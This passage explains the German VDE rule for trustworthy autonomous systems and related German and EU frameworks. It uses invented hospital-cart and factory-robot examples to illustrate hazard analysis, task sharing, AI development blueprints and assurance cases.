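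Putzer and Wozniak list typical characteristics, such as sensing the surroundings, recognising what others intend, making non-trivial decisions and learning new behaviour. A system need only have some of them. Taken literally, this definition would include a thermostat, which senses a room and acts on it, so it must rely mainly on the requirement for non-trivial decisions to exclude such simple devices. Their examples include driver assistance systems, which fit awkwardly with the usual meaning of "autonomous" as operating without human control.

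The unclear boundary of what counts as an A/C-system is a limited problem. A hospital cart that follows a painted line is probably not an A/C-system, while one that plans its own route probably is. Either could block a lift, so the hospital has reason to describe the whole application in both cases.

### A broad notion of trustworthiness

Developers who follow the rule aim for trustworthiness, of which safety is one aspect. For each product they choose a set of properties and keep it unchanged throughout the project. The definition quoted by the Johner Institute lists several kinds of safety, as well as security, usability, ethical and legal compliance, reliability, availability, maintainability and the intended function. The white paper also includes privacy.

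Treating these properties together helps developers notice conflicts. Suppose a hospital cart's emergency stop button works only with a staff code, so that visitors can't halt deliveries as a joke. This makes the cart more secure, but a visitor whose coat is caught in a wheel can't stop it. Separate security and safety teams might each approve their half of the design without noticing the conflict.

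The breadth also has risks. A company could leave out an awkward property at the start, although the Johner Institute reports that the choice of properties must consider user and regulatory requirements. Putzer and Wozniak call for balanced decisions where properties conflict, which could tempt a company to accept more danger for convenience. It would be safer to set the maximum tolerable risk of injury first, then balance the other properties within that limit.

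In *Artificial intelligence*, a fortiss interview about the rule, Putzer said that society has to supply the ethical principles, while the rule helps engineers show that a product follows them.

### Resolving conflicts between customers

The solution level starts with all the customers' requirements, including those that contradict each other. Developers have to turn these into one consistent concept. They set out the goals, the users, the relevant parts of the surroundings, and the machine's boundaries and interfaces.

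A driverless cart that takes medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards can illustrate the process. The example and its numbers are invented and do not come from the rule or the white paper.

The pharmacy wants every delivery to arrive within ten minutes. The ward managers want the cart to travel at no more than 0.5 metres per second, because many patients are unsteady on their feet. Each delivery involves a 300-metre drive and two minutes for the lift. At 0.5 metres per second the drive takes ten minutes, so the delivery takes twelve.

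The developers find that only 90 metres of the route run through wards. The cart can cover these at 0.5 metres per second in 180 seconds, and the other 210 metres, in service corridors, at 1.2 metres per second in 175 seconds. With the lift, the delivery takes just under eight minutes, which leaves about two minutes for stops. The ward managers get their speed limit wherever there are patients, provided that the hospital keeps patients out of the service corridors, which is a new requirement for the building.

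### The black box and the task share

Developers next describe the cart as a black box, specifying what others can observe. For example, the cart stops when someone stands in front of it, and after ten seconds it asks to pass. The developers don't yet consider how its software will recognise a person.

Putzer and Wozniak name the socio-technical work system as a typical black box model. In a work system, people and equipment carry out a task together in particular surroundings. Here the task is to get the right medicine to the right patient on time, and driving is only part of it. The system includes the cart, the pharmacist, the nurses, emergency teams, patients, visitors, the lift and the wireless network.

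A crucial part of the model is the task share, the division of work between the machine, its users and other elements. An easy way to start is to list what the cart's predecessor did, in this case a porter with a trolley:

| Task | With a porter | With the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Check and load the medicines | Pharmacist | Pharmacist |
| Carry them to the ward | Porter | Cart |
| Give up the lift in an emergency | Porter | Nobody yet |
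| Find a nurse and hand over urgent items | Porter | Nobody yet |
| Notice a leaking bag | Porter | Nobody yet |

The porter's job description might mention only the task in the second row. Porters did the rest because they were there and could see that it needed doing. If the developers replace only the task in the job description, the other three will disappear without anyone deciding to drop them.

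A completed table can still be wrong because it records who should do a task, not whether they can do it. Before the Tempe crash, Uber could have written "operator watches the road" in such a table, but someone would still have had to ask how long a person can keep watching when the car almost never makes a mistake.

### Where hazards come from

Putzer and Wozniak argue for starting with the whole application because they think most hazards come from putting a machine into an environment rather than from the machine alone. They therefore call the solution level the relevant origin of all hazards.

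They offer no count of hazards to support "most", and their own argument doesn't support "all". A lithium battery fire caused by a manufacturing defect is a hazard that arises inside the machine. The surroundings affect how many people the fire hurts, but a battery engineer can find and fix the defect without knowing anything about hospitals.

On another reading, the claim is true but almost trivial. Any injury needs someone to be injured, so every hazard depends on the surroundings to some extent. Read this way, the claim would not help developers decide where to look for hazards.

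It is easier to defend the more modest claim that developers cannot compile a reasonably complete list of hazards without describing where and how people will use the machine. The Tempe crash supports this, since the software's assumption that pedestrians use crosswalks was dangerous only on roads where people crossed elsewhere. But the best remedy was better software. Even if most hazards arise from the surroundings, manufacturers may be able to prevent most of them by changing the machine.

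### Two hazards absent from the cart alone

The first hazard in the hospital involves the lift. The cart waits for a clear path before it moves, and the lift doors stay open while anything stands between them. When the cart is halfway out of the lift, a porter parks a bed in front of it, so the cart waits and the doors stay open. An emergency team two floors below cannot take a patient to the operating theatre, even though every machine has met its specification, as with the blocked fire door.

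We can roughly estimate how often this might matter. Suppose the cart makes 60 deliveries a day, taking the lift out and back for a total of 120 rides, and something blocks its way out for five minutes on one ride in 100. The lift is then out of use for an average of six minutes a day, or one minute in 240. If emergency teams need the lift three times a day at random moments, they will find it blocked about once every 80 days. A manufacturer that tested one cart for a month in its own building would probably never see this happen, especially with no emergency teams there.

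The second hazard follows from the missing handover. The pharmacy sends an urgent antibiotic to a ward at nine in the evening. The cart arrives in eight minutes, parks in its usual place and reports a successful delivery. Both nurses are with other patients, and nobody opens the drawer for two hours, during which the patient's infection gets worse.

At the solution level, developers can assign requirements to the other elements as well as to the machine:

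| Element | Blocked lift | Uncollected medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Cart | Back into the lift if the way out is blocked, and get out at another floor | Alert a nurse on arrival, and again after three minutes |
| Staff | Keep beds out of a marked area in front of the lift | Name one nurse per shift to receive deliveries |
| Building | Refuse the cart's lift requests during an emergency | Provide a parking place in sight of the nurses' desk |

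Some of these requirements are more dependable than others. A busy porter will sometimes leave a bed in the marked area, so the cart has to be designed for that. If the hospital has a separate goods lift, restricting the cart to it would remove the first hazard without relying on anyone's memory. The second hazard is harder to remove by engineering, because a nurse still has to take the medicine to the patient.

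New requirements can also introduce new hazards. A cart that reverses into a lift may hit someone who has stepped in behind it. The lift's messages and the nurses' alerts may depend on the same wireless network, so one failure could disable both safeguards. The developers therefore have to repeat the analysis after changing the design, for example with STPA.

A more serious objection is that developers can misuse the table to pass their own problems on to others. A manufacturer can easily write "staff must keep the corridor clear" and then blame the staff after an accident. The hospital needs a chance to refuse such requirements, and it should refuse any that its staff cannot reliably meet.

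Manufacturers also design most products before they know who will buy them. If hospitals differ in just five relevant yes-or-no features, such as whether they have a goods lift, there are 32 possible combinations. According to the Johner Institute, the rule adapts a method from ISO 26262 for preparing a generic argument for machines without one fixed use. Such an argument has to rest on assumptions about the eventual workplace, so somebody still has to check them at each hospital. A manufacturer that draws a narrow boundary has less to check, which is an advantage when it sells simple carts to hundreds of customers.

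### Inside the machine

Once developers know what the cart has to do, they use a white box model to describe how it will produce that behaviour. This abstract model divides the behaviour into functions and skills, but developers choose between AI and conventional software later.

Putzer and Wozniak use three functions, which pass information to one another:

| Function | What it produces | Examples of skills |
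|---|---|---|
| Perception | A model of the current situation | Combining sensor data, classifying objects, recognising intentions |
| Deliberation | A plan of action | Choosing goals, planning a route |
| Execution | Commands to motors and other actuators | Setting priorities, reflexes, precise control |

Each function draws on two kinds of knowledge. One is available before the machine starts, such as what a hospital bed looks like. The other describes the present situation, such as a bed being in front of the lift. Perception uses the first kind to create the second. Deliberation then works out that the cart should leave the lift at another floor, and execution drives the wheels, stopping at once if a child runs behind the cart.

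This resembles the division into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting by McDermid and colleagues, but under the VDE rule developers derive the skills from the task share and the interactions with other elements. In the hospital, the cart has to give up the lift in an emergency, so perception needs a signal from the lift, and deliberation has to rank an emergency above a delivery. A team that started from what a cart needs in order to drive could easily build one that can't receive that signal.

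The white box also makes it harder to use AI to hide gaps in a specification. The Johner Institute warns that developers are tempted to write vague specifications and hope that a learning component will work out what it has to do. It argues that such a component can learn how to do a task, but developers still have to decide what the task is. For example, a team that has to write "recognise that a nurse has taken the urgent medicine" as a skill will at least notice that the cart has no sensor in its drawer.

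However, the model does not guarantee that developers have thought of every skill. Uber's developers had a function for predicting what pedestrians would do, but had left out the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

### Acceptance criteria

The last result of the solution level is a set of acceptance criteria, which Putzer and Wozniak require for both the machine's behaviour and its cooperation with others. A criterion for the cart's behaviour might be that it stops within half a metre, and one for cooperation might be that a nurse takes out an urgent medicine within five minutes of the cart's arrival.

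The second criterion is much closer to what patients need, but it is much harder to test. Suppose the hospital observes 20 urgent deliveries and nurses collect all of them in time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, this shows only that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 deliveries without a failure. At five urgent deliveries a day, that is more than a year and a half, during which staff and working routines would probably change.

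Engineers can run a braking test 3,000 times in a few weeks, which is one of the best arguments for basing as much of the safety case as possible on the machine itself. This suggests using the solution level to find hazards that depend on cooperation, then reducing that dependence wherever the design allows. For the uncollected antibiotic, the pharmacy's computer could call a second ward if nobody opened the drawer, and engineers could test that function thoroughly.

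Developers may also find the rule difficult to apply. In its review, the Johner Institute recommends the rule but complains that some passages are academic and imprecise, and that "risk" and "hazard" were undefined at the time. Some of the rule's objectives, tasks and activities repeat one another almost word for word. The working group had also postponed a planned seventh part, a guide to applying the rule that the reviewers thought readers needed. When VDE announced the complete rule in 2023, Welge was still calling on industry to test it so that the group could improve it.

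### Humans, technology and organisation

Another German document, DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers the people around a machine more broadly. It sets out which standards Germany needs, based on the work of more than 570 experts. One of its six main recommendations is to consider humans as part of the system in all phases of an AI system's life. This edition was also the first with a chapter on socio-technical systems.

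Under the recommendation, developers should choose technical components based on socio-technical requirements and involve the people a system affects. It also calls for a suitable organisational culture and for methods that support people from setting goals to operation. This is broader than the VDE rule's solution level but less precise. The phrase "an adequate organizational culture" is too vague for a developer to check, unlike the existence of a task share. Some vagueness is understandable because the document is a roadmap, identifying standards that others still have to write.

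The roadmap's human-technology-organisation (HTO) concept is more useful for analysing a workplace. It treats people, technology and the organisation as three subsystems linked by the work task. Designers consider each subsystem and each of the three connections between them. They also aim for joint optimisation, which means improving the technology and the organisation together. Trist had reached essentially the same conclusion about the coal mines.

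For the hospital cart, the three connections lead to different questions:

| Connection | Question for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Human and technology | Can a nurse wearing gloves open the drawer? |
| Human and organisation | Does the nurse who receives deliveries have time to do so? |
| Technology and organisation | Who may change the cart's speed limit, and who has to approve it? |

A solution-level description could easily leave out the second and third questions. Putzer and Wozniak mention the user, the surroundings and other elements, but they don't single out the organisation that employs the user. A team could follow their steps and specify exactly how a nurse receives a medicine without asking how many nurses work at night. Uber made this kind of staffing decision when it put one operator in each car instead of two, which changed what the operator could realistically do without changing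 the driving software.

DIN and DKE also describe four degrees of autonomy, which could make a task share more exact. A machine may act only after a person confirms, act unless a person vetoes it, act and inform people only if they ask, or act without involving them at all. The hospital could choose a degree for each task instead of only writing "cart" beside it. For example, the cart might choose its own route without telling anyone but need a nurse's confirmation before entering an isolation ward.

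HTO also has a weakness, because it is built around work. A patient with a walking frame plays no part in delivering medicines, but is one of the people the cart is most likely to hurt. The roadmap discusses effects on society, but a hospital that considered only its staff and equipment could overlook patients and visitors. The VDE rule handles this better because it lists a wider range of elements in the surroundings.

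DIN and DKE point out that in Germany, employers and employees' representatives are responsible for regulating pay and working conditions, and that technical standards can at best supplement their agreements. For example, requiring one nurse per shift to receive deliveries adds to somebody's workload, so the cart's developers can propose it, but the hospital may have to negotiate it with its staff.

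### How people's contributions go unnoticed

The Association of German Engineers (VDI) approaches the same problem through human reliability, meaning how dependably people do their part. Its expert recommendation *Berücksichtigung menschlicher Zuverlässigkeit bei der Gestaltung autonomer Systeme* ("Considering human reliability in the design of autonomous systems", 2022) is written for manufacturers, testing institutes, safety engineers, designers and ergonomists. The introduction states that safety assessments often underestimate people's positive contribution and overestimate the machine's.

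VDI sells the full recommendation, and the free introduction gives no figures for this claim. It refers only generally to accidents in highly automated industries, such as nuclear power and aviation. But such a bias is plausible, because people may file incident reports about human mistakes but often have nothing to report when someone prevents an accident.

The hospital's porters illustrate this, again with invented numbers. In 10,000 deliveries, they make 5 serious mistakes, such as leaving a medicine on the wrong ward, and correct 40 serious problems that other people caused. The hospital's records contain the 5 mistakes but few of the corrections. Judged by these records, a cart that never goes to the wrong ward would prevent 5 serious problems, but it would also let through the 40 that porters used to correct. Even if nurses caught three quarters of those, 10 would remain, twice as many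 as the porters caused.

The bias need not always favour the machine, however. If the porters corrected only 4 problems instead of 40, the cart would be an improvement even if nobody else caught any of them. Crash rates for human drivers reflect the accidents that drivers prevented through skill as well as those they caused, and Waymo's cars still had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes. People's hidden contributions are therefore a reason to compare overall results instead of counting human errors, but they are not a general argument against automation.

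VDI also has a section on events within and beyond what designers planned for, and a closely related one on how widely to draw the boundary of an assessment. On an ordinary day, the cart may do everything the hospital expected of it. But during a flood or a power cut, a porter could carry medicines up the stairs, take a message to another ward or help to move a patient. A comparison of ordinary deliveries would leave out this work.

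The hospital could measure part of this contribution before buying the cart. Someone could accompany the porters for a few weeks and record each time they corrected a problem, gave up the lift or went looking for a nurse. At the assumed rate of 40 corrections in 10,000 deliveries, and with 60 deliveries a day, the observer would see them correct a serious problem about every four days. A month would be enough to find out that porters do more than carry things, but far too short to learn what they would do in a flood.

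## The German VDE rule: from requirements to evidence and monitoring

By the end of the solution level, the developers of the hospital cart know what it has to do and which tasks fall to the nurses, the porters and the building. They still have to build the cart, show that it works, and notice if it later becomes unsafe.

Suppose they have agreed that on the wards, where the cart travels at 0.5 metres per second, it must stop within half a metre when a person gets in its way. The requirement and the numbers are invented, but the stages come from the lifecycle that Putzer and Wozniak describe:

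| Stage | What happens to the requirement |
|---|---|
| System level | Developers divide it among the sensors, computer and brakes |
| Technology level | They build each part from hardware, software or AI |
| Integration and testing | They test the cart, then the cart in the hospital |
| Acceptance and release | They compile the evidence and decide whether to sell the cart |
| After release | They monitor the cart in use and correct problems |

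The order is logical rather than a timetable, so a company can go through the stages once or repeat them in short cycles.

### Dividing the requirement

If the cart brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 12.5 centimetres to stop from ward speed. It covers the other 37.5 centimetres in 0.75 seconds, during which it must recognise the person, decide to stop and engage the brakes. The developers might allow 0.4 seconds for recognition, 0.1 for the decision and 0.15 for the brakes, which leaves 0.1 seconds spare.

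Putzer and Wozniak regard most of this as ordinary systems engineering, but they also require developers to be able to trace trustworthiness requirements through every level of the design. If a supplier later offers a cheaper camera that takes 0.55 seconds to recognise someone, an engineer can then see that the cart would need 0.8 seconds in total and break the ward requirement.

Developers can also give the same job to two parts. Suppose the camera misses one person in 100 and a laser scanner misses one in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 100,000 encounters. But both may be more likely to miss a patient lying on the floor after a fall. If one encounter in 500 involves such a patient, and the camera misses one in five of them and the scanner one in ten, these cases alone produce a double miss once in 25,000 encounters. The second sensor is still worth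 having, but as with the trolley's two brakes, multiplying the two miss rates overstates its benefit.

The focus also narrows to technology again at this stage. The camera and the brakes get detailed requirements at the next level down, but the nurses and the lift do not. Putzer and Wozniak's lifecycle diagram puts external elements on a separate path, labelled as outside the rule. This is partly sensible because a standard for engineers shouldn't prescribe a nurse's working day. But it means nobody has to develop the delivery rota as carefully as the brakes, even if a patient's antibiotic depends on it.

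### One level for several properties

Each requirement carries a Trustworthiness Performance Level (TPL), a single rating of how well the part has to perform, which replaces several ratings from the hazard analysis. Safety engineers usually rate how dependably a function must work, while security engineers rate how much confidence they need in a protection. Someone who programs the brake controller needs to know only the TPL.

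ISO 26262 does something similar for cars with its levels A to D, where D is the strictest. The level determines which methods developers should use. Of the 34 methods for developing software units that researchers examined, the standard highly recommends 27 at level D.

Putzer and Wozniak give neither a scale for the TPL nor a formula for combining the ratings, and a single level can hide a conflict. If the developers rate the cart's emergency stop button as very important, for example, they still have to settle the conflict between safety and security before they can decide whether visitors should be able to use it.

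Levels are also harder to apply to AI, because engineers have less experience of which methods make a neural network dependable enough for a given level. Developers can instead argue case by case that their chosen methods are sufficient. In *Neuer Standard* (2021), an interview in the German medical technology magazine *medizin&technik*, Putzer described the rule this way. For each phase, the rule lists possible methods, and developers choose among them and justify their choice.

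### Hardware, software or AI

At the technology level, the developers decide how to build each part. The brakes are hardware, and the route planner can be conventional software. According to VDE's summary of a 2022 draft, the rule refers developers to existing standards for both. It has its own process only for AI, which *AI-Blueprint for Deep Neural Networks* (Wozniak, Putzer and Cârlan, 2021) calls a third kind of technology alongside hardware and software.

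AI runs as software, so this needs some justification. Putzer and Wozniak accept that developing AI looks similar to developing other software up to a point. Selecting an algorithm is like selecting a programming language, and choosing the number of layers in a neural network is like designing a program's architecture. But requirements are hard to trace in a trained network, because nobody can identify the part that makes the cart stop for a patient on crutches.

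This is convincing for neural networks but not for everything that VDE counts as AI. VDE's examples of AI include A* search, a standard method for finding the shortest route. A programmer writes A* line by line and can trace each line to a requirement. Engineers might do better to ask whether they can trace how a part works than whether it counts as AI.

The developers could also avoid depending on AI. A laser scanner can stop the cart for any obstacle without recognising what it is. If the scanner alone met the ward requirement, a mistake by the camera's network would delay the cart but not injure anyone. However, a scanner that sweeps the corridor at shin height may miss an arm stretched out on the floor, so this cart needs the network too.

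### The AI Blueprint

An AI Blueprint is a template for developing one type of AI. Developers start with the requirements and the TPL, follow the template's phases, and end with a finished AI element and a rating of its trustworthiness. Putzer and Wozniak want separate blueprints because AI methods differ so much. For example, a network that learns from pictures has little in common with a planner that reasons from written rules.

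The example is for neural networks that learn from labelled data. Developers design the network, prepare the data, train the network, and check the result of each phase before they install the network in the product. They keep three sets of data. The network learns from the training set, the developers use the validation set to decide when to stop training, and they save the test set for the final checks. If they kept adjusting the network to improve its test score, the score would no longer show how well the network handles unfamiliar pictures.

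The choice of data matters at least as much as the sequence of steps. Putzer told medizin&technik that developers who train a network to recognise cancer have to include rare forms in the same proportion as common ones, or the data will skew its results. They also have to examine the network's mistakes, which sometimes depend on the shade of a single pixel.

Fallen patients are the rare form of person the cart must recognise. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 pictures of people in the test set show someone on the floor. A network that misses all 10 and recognises everyone else scores 99.9 per cent. The developers therefore need a separate score for fallen patients. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the network misses fewer than one in 100 fallen patients, they need about 300 pictures without a miss. Using 300 frames from one video of one actor would not be enough.

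Someone also has to think of fallen patients, and a nurse is more likely to do so than a programmer. The Johner Institute reports that, under the rule, developers define the terms they use to describe the product's use, and later turn this vocabulary into measures of how well the data cover that use. If the vocabulary at the solution level includes "fallen patient", these measures should reveal that the pictures show none. The blueprint is unlikely to reveal the gap if nobody mentioned falls at that level.

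Putzer and Wozniak write that following a blueprint produces an element guaranteed to meet its dependability requirements. That claim is too strong for a network that has to cope with situations missing from its data. Putzer was more cautious in the 2021 interview, saying that no standard could yet protect every kind of AI from all mistakes.

### The uncertainty confidence indicator

The finished element comes with a rating called the uncertainty confidence indicator (UCI). The TPL expresses how good the element has to be, and the UCI indicates how much trust the developers' methods and measurements justify. If the UCI is too low, the developers can improve the network or redesign the cart so that it relies less on the network.

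Engineers already know how to deal with faults caused by worn parts and design mistakes. Putzer argues that AI adds another type, uncertainty-related faults, which arise from how a network compresses data and how it selects and combines features. These faults can occur even when the computer works perfectly and the code has no errors.

Putzer and Wozniak do not give a formula for the UCI. One team might base it on test results and another on the network's confidence scores, so their values would not be comparable. Any value also depends on the test conditions. Suppose the network misses 0.1 per cent of people in daylight but 2 per cent at night, when the hospital dims the lights. If a third of deliveries take place at night, it misses about 0.7 per cent overall, seven times the daytime figure. The AI team can measure this only if someone tells them that the hospital dims the lights at night.

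### Testing the cart and the hospital

Developers then put the parts together and check the cart against its technical design, using inspections, simulations and further hazard analysis. After that, they check the whole solution, including the people, against the original requirements.

A test in a hall can show that the cart stops in front of a dummy within 45 centimetres. A trial on a ward might show that nurses have learned to stop the cart by stepping in front of it, because this is the quickest way to reach the drawer. They would then rely on the brakes many times a day, which the developers had not planned for.

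The Johner Institute warns that companies can draw false conclusions from tests that ignore how and where people will use the product. The rule calls for developers to address this problem but cannot always specify how. When VDE announced the complete rule in 2023, Welge, the working group's co-chair, acknowledged "gaps on verification methods" and called for more research. These gaps matter because even a well-organised process needs tests that can reveal a bad product.

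### The assurance case and release

The results go into a trustworthiness assurance case. It works like a safety case but covers every property that the developers chose at the start. For the ward requirement, it might contain:

- **Claim:** on the wards, the cart stops within half a metre when a person gets in its way.
- **Argument:** the camera or the scanner recognises the person within 0.4 seconds, and the computer and brakes then stop the cart in the remaining distance.
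- **Evidence:** the network's test results, including fallen patients and dim light, braking tests, and a trial on a ward.
- **Assumptions:** staff clean the camera every week, and the hospital keeps patients out of the service corridors, where the cart travels at 1.2 metres per second.

The manufacturer has tested everything except the assumptions, and these now contain most of the hospital's work. A manufacturer can easily write "staff clean the camera", but only the hospital can show that they do. This is a good reason to give the operator its own part of the argument.

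Before release, the company sets criteria for starting production and assesses the solution thoroughly. Putzer summarised the aim as explaining why you believe what you have built is safe. This is reasonable, but a company that wants to sell its product may be too easily convinced by its own explanation, and an assessor who can refuse the release is a better safeguard against this than a longer document.

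### After release

Part 6 of the rule covers the product in use. It includes market surveillance, which here means the company monitoring its own product, and corrective and preventive action (CAPA), which means removing the causes of problems that have occurred or might occur. Putzer and Wozniak count users' dissatisfaction among these problems, as well as malfunctions. In their lifecycle, developers return to whichever earlier phase the problem came from.

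Suppose the hospital opens an outpatient clinic, and patients start to reach it through 60 metres of service corridor. The cart's sudden stops there increase from 2 a month to 15. An engineer would find no malfunction, but would find the cause immediately by checking the assumptions about who uses the corridor. At 1.2 metres per second, the cart needs 1.5 metres to stop. If a patient stepped out of a doorway one metre ahead, the cart would hit them at about 1 metre per second.

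Slowing the cart to ward speed on those 60 metres adds 70 seconds. The delivery then takes just over nine minutes, still within the pharmacy's ten-minute limit. If patients used all 210 metres of service corridor, the delivery would take twelve minutes, and the developers would have to return to the solution level and reopen the dispute between the pharmacy and the wards.

Part 2 of the rule, on management, is relevant because somebody has to notice the sudden stops. VDE's summary of this part divides management into duties at company level, during the project and after release, and includes planning resources and tracking activities. A company that took these duties seriously would make somebody responsible for watching its carts, whereas Uber had no such safety manager for its test cars.

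However, these duties concern the organisation that develops the product. The summary doesn't mention hospital management, which decides how many nurses work at night and whether staff have time to report a near miss. The manufacturer can count sudden stops from the cart's records, but it won't learn about an unopened drawer or a new clinic unless it records the right data or the hospital tells it.

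Products that keep learning in use need additional checks. A cart that works among healthy staff might learn that people usually step aside and begin to brake later, which would be dangerous on a ward where patients move slowly. Putzer suggests testing such a system regularly with a fixed set of data and having a person assess the results, or preventing it from learning from unusual cases. Freezing the cart's software between tested updates seems safer, because the evidence for its release then still applies to the version in use.

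### From the 2020 concepts to the 2025 parts

The rule took much longer to finish than its developers expected. fortiss' *Artificial intelligence for sure AI quality is now verifiable* reported that four parts were complete and the last two were due in early 2021. In September 2023, VDE announced that customers could buy all six parts, but its catalogue dates the current editions of three of them to July 2025.

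| Part | Subject | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terms and concepts | July 2021 |
| 2 | Management | June 2021 |
| 3 | Solution level | July 2025 |
| 4 | System level | July 2025 |
| 5 | Technology level | July 2025 |
| 6 | After release | June 2021 |
| 7 | Application guide | None; postponed |

VDE called the rule complete in 2023 without the application guide, and the three parts from 2025 did not fill that gap.

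The VDE rule kept the main structure described in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020), in a version that predates the fortiss white paper by eight months. The paper's solution, system and technology levels are now the titles of parts 3, 4 and 5. The AI Blueprint was still in the 2022 draft of part 5. According to the draft's summary, developers define, qualify and apply blueprints, and the appendix contains examples.

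The evidence about the TPL and the UCI is weaker. VDE's description of the 2025 edition of part 5 mentions blueprints but neither rating. Most of the same text appeared with part 6 in 2021, so we can learn little from it about what has changed since then. The description of part 3 is even less informative because it largely repeats the text for the management part. A company that has read only the 2020 white paper should therefore check both ratings against the current parts before building a process around them.

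### Use and reviews

Published examples of companies applying the rule are hard to find, but this is only weak evidence that nobody does, since some companies may use it without publishing. The clearest public work is by the people who developed the rule, such as the blueprint for neural networks by Wozniak and colleagues. Research has also influenced the rule. The partners in the LOPAAS research project submitted its results to the rule's working group and to two other standards efforts, according to *Safety in AI systems* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation.

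A general rule competes with rules written for specific industries. Naval Today's *DNV greenlights TKMS autonomous unmanned watercraft* (2026) reports that DNV, which classifies ships, gave approval in principle to the 25-metre demonstrator of a German underwater vehicle, the Modifiable Underwater Mothership (MUM). The approval confirms that the shipbuilder TKMS followed DNV's rule for underwater technology and its guideline for autonomous and remotely operated vessels. A shipbuilder that needs DNV's approval has good reason to start with DNV's rules and may see little benefit in a second framework.

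The same project included a study of trustworthiness that did not use the VDE rule. For *Trust your MUM*, Schmitz and Braun (2025) interviewed 21 potential operators, including marine researchers and people from ship safety and offshore energy. Besides reliable sensors and spare propulsion, they wanted training for emergencies and continued support from the manufacturer after delivery. The sample was small and not representative, but the interviews suggest that users judge the company along with the machine, which supports giving management and monitoring their own parts in a standard.

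The most detailed review of the rule is still the Johner Institute's, published when part 3 was awaiting approval and parts 4 and 5 were not yet out. The institute praised the rule for covering the whole life of a product, for its clear and largely complete terminology, and for its treatment of uncertainty, which it considered a useful addition to the standards for medical devices. Besides criticizing the style, it objected that the rule did not specify which measures suited which risks and that it required people who could turn abstract concepts into practice. The 2025 editions may have fixed some of these problems, but the review cannot be used to judge whether they did. The lack of an application guide is still a fair complaint, especially for a small company that cannot afford specialists.

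### What the rule counts for in law

The rule is voluntary and is not a harmonised European standard. The European Commission requests harmonised standards from recognised bodies such as CEN and CENELEC and lists them in the EU's Official Journal. Following one gives a manufacturer a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The VDE rule does not provide this presumption, so manufacturers that use it have to argue for themselves that their products meet the requirements.

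The assurance case could help with that argument, since it collects the evidence in one place. But the Johner Institute reported that nobody planned to harmonise the rule, and it thought official assessors of medical devices were unlikely to demand it. fortiss hoped the rule could lead to a quality seal for AI, and Putzer hoped it might one day become the basis for official tests. A seal would help buyers only if an independent body checked the products.

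For the hospital cart, the more pressing law is the EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Where relevant, it requires mobile machines that work without constant human control to have a function that lets a supervisor receive information from them remotely and stop them. This extends the legal boundary to a person outside the machine, but not to the number of machines that person supervises.

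The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves, fully or partly, through machine learning. A cart that learns to recognise people while in use would probably need this assessment. It is less clear whether a cart whose network stops learning before release would need it, so stopping the learning may affect how the manufacturer gets the cart approved.

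The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, builds on such product laws. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product for which one of the laws listed in the act requires third-party assessment. The original act applied the duties for such AI from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, partly because the harmonised standards were late. Manufacturers should therefore plan from the act's current text.

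VDE presented its rule in 2023 as a basis for standards under the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC can adopt concepts from it, but those concepts gain legal weight only through their own standard. Until then, the cart's manufacturer can use the VDE rule to organise its work, but still has to show separately that the cart meets each legal requirement.

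## A factory robot fleet: dividing the safety argument between manufacturer and operator

In its assurance case for the hospital cart, the manufacturer could only assume that staff cleaned the camera and kept patients out of the service corridors. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Kläs (2022) propose that the company using a machine should itself argue that such conditions are met. Their paper reports on ExamAI, a German project on testing AI. The European Machinery Directive and its standards did not cover safety functions based on machine learning, which made autonomous mobile robots harder to introduce.

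The example is a fleet of driverless transport robots in a factory with ceiling cameras. The manufacturer claims that the fleet is acceptably safe for its intended use, and the operator claims that it is acceptably safe as the operator actually uses it.

### Two arguments for one fleet

The details of this example, including the floor markings, the trained staff and the numbers, are invented. The robots carry parts through a hall at up to 2 metres per second. A robot takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 3 metres to stop from full speed. At a corner hidden by a rack, its own laser scanner may detect someone only 1 metre ahead, so the robot must be travelling at no more than 1 metre per second to stop in time. The ceiling cameras can detect a person behind the rack earlier, so the robots can take the corner at full speed.

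| | Manufacturer | Operating company |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Used as intended, the robots do not run into people | The robots do not run into people in this hall, on any shift |
| Argument | The cameras report anyone near a robot's path in time for it to stop | The manufacturer's claim holds, and the company uses the fleet as intended |
| Evidence | Detection trials and braking tests | Approved layout, floor markings, training records |
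| Assumptions | The cameras can see every walkway and detect people in their work clothes | The robots stop within 3 metres, and software updates do not change this |

The operating company can rely on the manufacturer's claim about the brakes without testing them again, but it has to make the manufacturer's assumptions true. Adler and Kläs give the example of an infrared camera whose ability to detect people depends on their clothing. The manufacturer's argument assumes suitable clothing, so the operating company has to issue it and claim in its own argument that everyone in the hall wears it, including visitors. The manufacturer also has to make the company's assumptions true. The company assumes a stopping distance of 3 metres, so the manufacturer has to guarantee that distance after every update.

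McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), of DNV, arrived at a similar division in *A modular risk concept for complex systems* after trying to build a single assurance case for an autonomous ferry. The case needed too many claims with too many connections, and the companies involved did not necessarily want to show each other all the details. They therefore split it into contracts, each with a guarantee and the assumptions it depends on. A contract is satisfied if the guarantee holds whenever all its assumptions do. For example, the contract for the ferry's navigation software includes the assumption that someone has entered a valid route and a safe minimum distance, which the company deploying the ferry guarantees.

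Analysts can then ask whether a guarantee could fail even though all its assumptions are true, and whether an assumption could be false even though the guarantee meant to support it is true.

### What happens on the night shift

The factory's managers have marked storage bays on the floor and trained staff to stack pallets there no higher than 2 metres. At ten one night, a late delivery arrives when the bays are full. The night shift stacks the pallets 4 metres high on unmarked floor beside a walkway.

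The nearest camera is 6 metres above the floor, and the far side of the stack is 6 metres from the point directly below the camera. A 2-metre stack there would hide a 1.5-metre-tall worker only within 75 centimetres of its far side. The 4-metre stack hides the same worker up to 7.5 metres behind it, an area that includes the walkway.

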